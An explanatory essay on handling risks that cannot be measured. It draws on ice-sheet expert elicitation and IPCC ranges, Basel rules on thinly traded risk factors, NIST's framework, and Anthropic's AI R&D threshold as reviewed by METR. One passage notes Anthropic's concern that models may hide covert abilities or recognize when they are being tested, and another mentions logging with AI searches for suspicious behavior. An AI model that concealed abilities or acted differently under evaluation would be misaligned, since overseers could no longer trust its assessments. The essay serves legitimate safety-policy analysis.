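Structured expert judgment is a form of expert elicitation that tests the experts before relying on them. They first answer questions whose answers the organizers already know, giving ranges instead of single numbers. If an expert's 90% ranges contain the truth nine times in ten, the expert judges uncertainty well. An expert whose ranges are both reliable and narrow gets more weight.

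The experts then give ranges for the real question, such as how much ice Greenland will lose by 2100 at a given level of warming, and the organizers combine the answers by weight. Suppose one expert has a weight of 0.7 and sees a 10% chance that an ice sheet will raise sea level by more than half a meter, while another has a weight of 0.3 and sees a 40% chance. The combined estimate is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 40%, or 19%.

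In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) applied the method to the Greenland, East Antarctic and West Antarctic ice sheets. After adding glaciers and the expansion of warming water, they found about a 1-in-20 chance that the sea would rise more than 2 meters by 2100 under high emissions. Allowing for the ice sheets to lose ice quickly at the same time raised the estimates by roughly 15%. They recommended that planners consider scenarios above 2 meters.

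### A separate curve for the extreme case

The 2021 report combined four sets of ice-sheet estimates without averaging them. It assigned medium confidence to two sets, which came from groups of ice-sheet models. It assigned low confidence to the other two, one from a single model that included collapsing ice cliffs and one from the expert judgment study.

The main range uses only the first two sets. It runs from the lower of their 17th percentiles to the higher of their 83rd percentiles. A wider range, calculated for low and very high emissions, also includes the other two sets. If the 83rd percentile were 0.9 meters in one set and 1.5 meters in another, the range would extend to 1.5 meters. Its width would show how much the methods disagree, without anyone having to estimate the probability that the ice-cliff model is right.

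The summary for policymakers shows the top of the wider range for very high emissions as a dashed line labeled a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline". The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration, a research program on one of West Antarctica's largest glaciers, rounds the IPCC's figures to 40–80 centimeters this century, or almost 2 meters if runaway ice loss occurs.

The label "low-likelihood" is the weakest part of the design. The IPCC applies it to outcomes whose probability is low "or not well known", and for ice sheets the second meaning is the important one. A reader who sees only the label may conclude that scientists have estimated the probability and found it small, which was the mistake of the first three reports.

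Kopp and colleagues, all of whom have worked on IPCC assessments, write that the misreadings of the 2013 report helped motivate the change. California, New York City and New Jersey had already tried similar formats. Criticism therefore contributed to the change, as did new models, the expert study and local governments' need for a number. It is still unclear whether the new format leads to better coastal planning.

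### Objections to the high figures

Expert judgment can't create knowledge that the experts don't have. An expert may do well on the test questions and still be wrong about an ice sheet in 2100, and experts who have read the same papers may share a mistake. These are good reasons for low confidence, but leaving out formal expert judgment doesn't remove opinion from a projection. The 2013 report took the middle 90% of its model results and, on informal judgment, gave that range about a two-in-three chance of containing the actual outcome.

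Publishing an extreme case beside a better-supported one can also make them look equally trustworthy. A draft of Maryland's assessment put both in tables, but a later version moved the higher projections to the text to avoid this. The IPCC showed the two together, with a dashed line to mark the difference, because its earlier caveats had been easy to miss.

The curve also assumes very high emissions, well above those that current policies lead to. There was too little research for the IPCC to calculate a wider range for any scenario between that one and the low one, so a planner who expects intermediate emissions has no matching extreme case. Under low emissions, the extra rise from unstable ice appears to be relatively small.

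A high projection can also lead a city to overspend, but the city doesn't have to build for 2 meters of sea-level rise now. It can build a lower sea wall with foundations strong enough for a taller one, and raise the wall if the ice sheet starts to collapse. The extreme case matters more for anything that can't be moved or raised later.

### Is the ice-cliff mechanism real?

The highest sea-level projections depend heavily on the collapse of ice cliffs. Under very high emissions, the model that includes this collapse projects a rise of 9.5 to 16.2 meters by 2300, while the other methods project 1.7 to 6.3 meters.

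Research since 2021 has weakened the case for a rapid collapse of this kind. Dartmouth's *Study Finds Highest Prediction of Sea-Level Rise Unlikely* describes a test on Thwaites Glacier with three high-resolution models. The researchers note that nobody has observed the mechanism and earlier tests used only one low-resolution model. But Scientific American cautions that the result doesn't mean Thwaites is stable. Sun and Gudmundsson, in *The potential of Marine Ice Cliff Instability for Amundsen Sea glaciers revisited*, also point out that few modeling studies have explored the possibility.

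CPOM's *How satellite altimetry is improving projections of Antarctic ice loss* (2026) reports that Thwaites Glacier could be losing 180 to 200 billion tons of ice a year by 2067, almost as much as all of Antarctica loses now. That would raise the sea by roughly half a millimeter a year, since about 360 billion tons of ice raise it by a millimeter. This is a serious loss from one glacier but far below the pace needed for a 2-meter rise by 2100. The study does not address whether the glacier's cliffs will collapse.

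If further work rules out the collapse of ice cliffs this century, the IPCC can lower the dashed curve without changing its main range. It would also have to revisit the expert estimates, because some experts may have had the same mechanism in mind when giving their highest figures.

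## What three sets of rules require when a risk cannot be measured

The IPCC dealt with ice-sheet collapse one report at a time, but some organizations set a rule in advance for risks they can't measure. International banking rules require a bank to hold extra capital against a risk for which it lacks data. A US government framework for AI directs organizations to record such risks. Anthropic's safety policy relies on the company's own judgment of how much AI is speeding up its research. OpenAI, by contrast, has a rule that it tracks a risk only if the risk is measurable.

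### Banks pay for missing data

A bank that trades bonds, shares and currencies must hold capital, which is money from its shareholders that can absorb losses. It can use its own model to calculate how much it needs if its regulator gives permission. The model relies on how each risk factor, such as an exchange rate or the interest rate on a company's debt, has moved in the past. If a bond rarely trades, its last recorded price may stay the same for weeks, so a model that uses that price will treat the bond as very safe.

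The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a group of central banks and regulators whose standards countries write into their own laws. Its *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) allows a bank to include a risk factor in its model only if the bank has enough "real" prices for it, from actual trades or from quotes at which a dealer was committed to trade. The bank can count only one price a day, and it needs either at least 24 in the past 12 months, with at least four in every 90-day period, or at least 100 in the 12 months, however they are spread.

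| Invented price record over 12 months | Result |
|---|---|
| 30 prices, evenly spread | Passes |
| 30 prices, but only 3 from June to August | Fails |
| 20 prices, evenly spread | Fails |
| 100 prices, all in the first five months | Passes, though regulators can still reject poor data |

When a risk factor fails, the bank must still estimate how much it would lose on that factor in a period of severe market stress, assuming it needs at least 20 days to get out of the position. The estimate must be at least as cautious as the model's standard for other risks, which is the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. If the bank can't produce a scenario that its regulator accepts, it must use the largest possible loss. For a bond it owns, that is the bond's whole value.

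Suppose a bank has four risk factors that fail, and would lose $10 million on each. For most kinds of risk factor, the standard combines the losses like this:

charge = √[ (0.6 × sum of the losses)² + 0.64 × sum of the squared losses ]

The losses add up to 40, and 0.6 times 40 is 24, which is 576 when squared. The squared losses add up to 400, and 0.64 times 400 is 256. Adding 576 and 256 gives 832, and the square root of that is about 28.8, so the bank needs about $28.8 million in capital on top of what its model requires. It would need $20 million if it could treat the four losses as unrelated, and $40 million if it had to assume they would all happen together. The committee chose 0.6 as a compromise between the two, and that figure is hard to check because these risk factors have the least data.

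Banks have complained since the first version of the rule, in 2016, that the charge is excessive, partly because of how it treats hedges. If a bank owns a rarely traded bond and has bet against a similar bond that trades every day, a gain on one should mostly offset a loss on the other. But if the first bond fails the data test and the second passes, the rule can put the two positions into separate calculations, and the bank may have to hold capital against both. Banks also point out that trading in some markets slows every summer, which is weak evidence of how risky those markets are.

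The committee accepted part of this. The 2016 version allowed at most a month between prices and mostly added the losses together, so the bank in the example would have needed the full $40 million. The charge can still be too high for a particular position, but some overcharging is useful because it gives banks a reason to find more prices. However, a bank might avoid the charge without learning anything, by leaving the market or by switching to the regulators' standard formula, which has no such data test.

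There is little evidence yet of how banks respond to the charge. Canada and Japan began applying the new market risk rules in 2024. In June 2025 the European Commission postponed them for a second time, to January 1, 2027, and the next month British regulators proposed delaying the part on banks' own models until 2028. US regulators never completed the version they proposed in 2023. As of early December 2026, the charge does not yet apply to European, British or American banks.

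A similar charge would be harder to set for AI. A bank can't lose more on a bond than it paid, but nobody knows the largest loss a manipulative chatbot could cause. Regulators could still copy the incentive. For example, they could limit a model to a small number of users until its developer tested for a harm it had left out of its risk assessment. The developer would then face some of the consequences of the missing data, which fall on users when a company enters the harm as zero.

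### NIST asks for a written record

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Under its Measure 1.1 provision, organizations should start by measuring the most significant risks, and should document the risks that "will not – or cannot – be measured". Under Measure 3.2, they should consider ways of tracking risks that are difficult to assess with current techniques or that have no metric yet. NIST also warns in the framework that being unable to measure a risk doesn't mean the risk is high or low.

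The words "will not" cover risks that an organization could measure but has decided not to. A careful organization would record whether it couldn't measure a risk or chose not to. In the earlier housing example, city staff could write that they hadn't counted people who give up after a wrong refusal because the city keeps no record of them. To track the problem, they could phone 200 refused applicants every three months and ask what happened next. They still wouldn't know the yearly loss, but they could notice if it was growing.

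It is hard to tell how many organizations document the risks they don't measure, because NIST doesn't collect these records or require anyone to publish them. Published documents suggest that the practice is uncommon, since most safety benchmarks and company frameworks don't explain what they leave out. Cohere was an exception, giving a written reason for excluding nuclear risks.

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, is a more detailed example. Its section on misaligned AI lists limitations, including that models might have stronger covert abilities than the company believes and might recognize more often that they are being tested. Anthropic can't measure these risks well, but it included them in the same document as its overall assessment. The report shows that such a record is possible, though nothing suggests that Anthropic made it because of NIST's framework.

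The framework doesn't require an organization to delay a product, add a safeguard or spend money because its list of unmeasured risks is long. The planners of SIOP-62 could have complied with Measure 1.1 by writing "fire: not measured" and still assigned the same number of weapons.

### Anthropic judges whether AI is speeding up its research

One danger that Anthropic tries to judge but can't measure directly is that AI could automate or greatly speed up AI research. Other dangerous abilities might then arrive faster than anyone could prepare for them. Under the policy in force at the start of 2026, a model that could fully automate entry-level AI research would have crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. Anthropic would then have had to identify the main risks from a model with the wrong goals and explain how it had reduced them.

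In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. But it said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. Anthropic therefore did much of what crossing the threshold would have required, without first having to settle whether the model had crossed it. This was a sensible response to doubt, because an unnecessary report does far less harm than a missed danger.

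Two weeks later the company rewrote its policy. It now has to publish a risk report every three to six months, and it has replaced the threshold. According to the July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic will consider the new threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It will also consider the threshold met if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which requires two judgments:

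- The company must "observe or expect" progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it has sustained without that help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

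Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. A company progressing at double the rate would multiply that gain by itself, for an 81-fold gain in one year, not 18-fold. Doubling each researcher's productivity might bring much less, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to run.

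The comparison is difficult because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. The policy partly accounts for this by requiring only that AI's role be plausible, so the company doesn't have to prove what caused an acceleration before acting on it.

The policy also has a gap like those found elsewhere in AI testing. Its threshold covers automated research in any field where rapid progress could threaten international security, including energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI. But for now Anthropic tests only AI research, partly because it is "more tractable to assess" than the other fields. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the company had used AI research as an "early proxy" for the others because it understood that field best.

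Anthropic also chose AI research as the proxy because it probably suits current models and automating it could speed up everything else. The proxy will work if AI research is automated before the other fields, but it could fail if a model became very good at designing some kind of weapon while still a mediocre AI researcher. Separate thresholds for chemical and biological weapons cover part of that gap, but the tests might not detect a model that transformed robotics or other weapons research.

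### METR reads the unpublished figures

In an external review in May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion on automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. METR also objected that the report's argument overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

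The August report, which covered the period up to July 15, said that AI was making research faster but not yet twice as fast. By then, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's clearest tests had saturated, meaning that models did so well on them that the tests no longer distinguished one level of ability from the next.

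The version that Anthropic shared privately with METR was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", and METR calculated from the report's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

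In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that METR thought the public report had understated the acceleration, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July. Anthropic may therefore have reached the right conclusion in August and still misled readers about how close the call was. No method in use could distinguish a figure of 1.97 from 2.

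METR also made its own estimate. From August 12 to October 29, it examined internal records and interviewed about 15 employees, but it didn't test the unreleased models itself. It relied partly on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, and it compared the recent pace of improvement with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate of the recent pace | Multiple of the earlier pace |
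|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Same index, with other assumptions about how hard the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgment of most of the team | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |

The third row comes from Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and the others come from Brinsa. The range in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR thought most of the alternatives behind the second row fit the data about equally well, so the wider range better reflects what the benchmarks can establish. The benchmarks consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, and it is uncertain how far the gains extend to open-ended research.

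METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, other causes alone would have raised it to only about 1.2 times. Anthropic's staff had no agreed figure. In informal polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated these answers as very loose evidence.

In a later METR post about public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these abilities are "getting harder to measure". Better access to company records can help, but the public doesn't have it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other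 AI developers.

Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he suggested that Congress obtain the full version. The company's concern is reasonable, because publishing methods for speeding up AI research could increase the danger that the policy is about. That concern supports showing the evidence to a regulator in private, but it is a poor reason to ask the public to take the result on trust.

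### A threshold met on expected progress

Zinner traces how Anthropic went further than its August report in the documents for its stock market listing. On October 26 the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that this had occurred in the past, and by then it was also saying it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

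A few days earlier, Ajeya Cotra had gone further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), interpreting METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view.

Acting on expected progress makes sense when the evidence arrives late. Benchmark scores reflect research that finished months earlier, so a company that waited for proof of a doubling in the scores would start preparing after it had begun. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the redacted material. The filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

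The announcement came in a securities filing, and Zinner found no separate statement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors can sue a company whose prospectus hides a known risk, so securities law may have influenced the disclosure as much as the safety policy did.

Meeting the threshold has few automatic consequences. The policy lists what Anthropic plans to do, such as keeping logs of all critical AI development, using AI to search those logs for suspicious behavior, and attempting ambitious security research. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but the company says it can't commit to following them on its own. By contrast, a bank that fails the Basel data test has to hold more capital, whatever its managers think of the risk.

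Even the duty to get an outside review is unclear. The policy requires one when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, one that Anthropic has concluded crosses the automated-research threshold. But Anthropic based its determination that the threshold had been met on future models. In the document it published with Claude Mythos 5.2 a day earlier, Anthropic said it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. On a literal reading, the company has met the threshold but has no model that triggers the review. It could remove the doubt by commissioning a review of its next report anyway.

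The overall risk ratings in these reports are also hard to use. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Readers can't tell whether the company thinks the risk has grown by 10% or tenfold, or which rating would make it stop.

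### How large would the unmeasured harm have to be?

Break-even analysis, the method used in the housing example, gives a decision-maker something to do with a risk after recording it.

Suppose a company can release a model now or wait three months for better safeguards against manipulation. The figures are invented. Waiting would cost the company and its customers $60 million but give staff time to fix other faults that would have caused $15 million in damage. Counting only the measured effects, releasing now is better by $45 million. The company has no estimate of the damage from manipulation, so the comparison leaves it out.

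Suppose also that the new safeguards would prevent half of the damage. Waiting is then worthwhile if half of the expected damage is more than $45 million, so the expected damage must be more than $90 million. The break-even probability is $90 million divided by the damage manipulation would do if it happened.

| Damage if it happens | Waiting is better if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| $300 million | 30% |
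| $900 million | 10% |
| $3 billion | 3% |
| $30 billion | 0.3% |

For damage of $3 billion, the company needs to know only whether the probability is above 3%, which is a much easier question than how dangerous the model is. It could look at past fraud losses and run a trial in which people talk to the model, or ask specialists through structured expert judgment, the method used for the ice sheets. The company can release the model if the estimate is 0.1% to 1%, and should wait if it is 5% to 20%. An estimate of 1% to 10% includes the 3% threshold, so better evidence could change the decision and is worth paying for.

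The result depends on how well the safeguards work. If they prevented only a tenth of the damage, waiting would be worthwhile only if the expected damage exceeded $450 million. The break-even probability for a $3 billion harm would rise from 3% to 15%, and waiting would not be worthwhile for a $300 million harm even if it were certain to happen. The company might then do better to look for different safeguards than to argue about the probability.

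A company that counts only the damages it expects to pay in court will find a much higher break-even point than a regulator who counts everyone's losses. The calculation should therefore state who bears each loss, and someone outside the company should be able to see it.

Break-even analysis is much less useful for extreme disasters. If the possible damage were $3 trillion, waiting would be better at any probability above about 1 in 33,000. Nobody can reliably tell whether the probability of an event that has never happened is 1 in 33,000 or 1 in a million. In such cases a fixed rule is more practical. For example, a rule could say that a company must have certain safeguards before it releases a model with certain abilities.

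For less extreme choices, the same reasoning would make Anthropic's factor of two less important. METR's benchmark estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9, so they can't establish whether the pace has doubled, but many decisions may not depend on that. If keeping full logs of AI development is worth the cost once research is going 1.5 times as fast, the company should start at 1.5, whether the true figure in July was 1.97 or 2.03. Only measures that are too expensive to justify below a doubling have to wait for a more precise estimate. Anthropic's policy already suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards.
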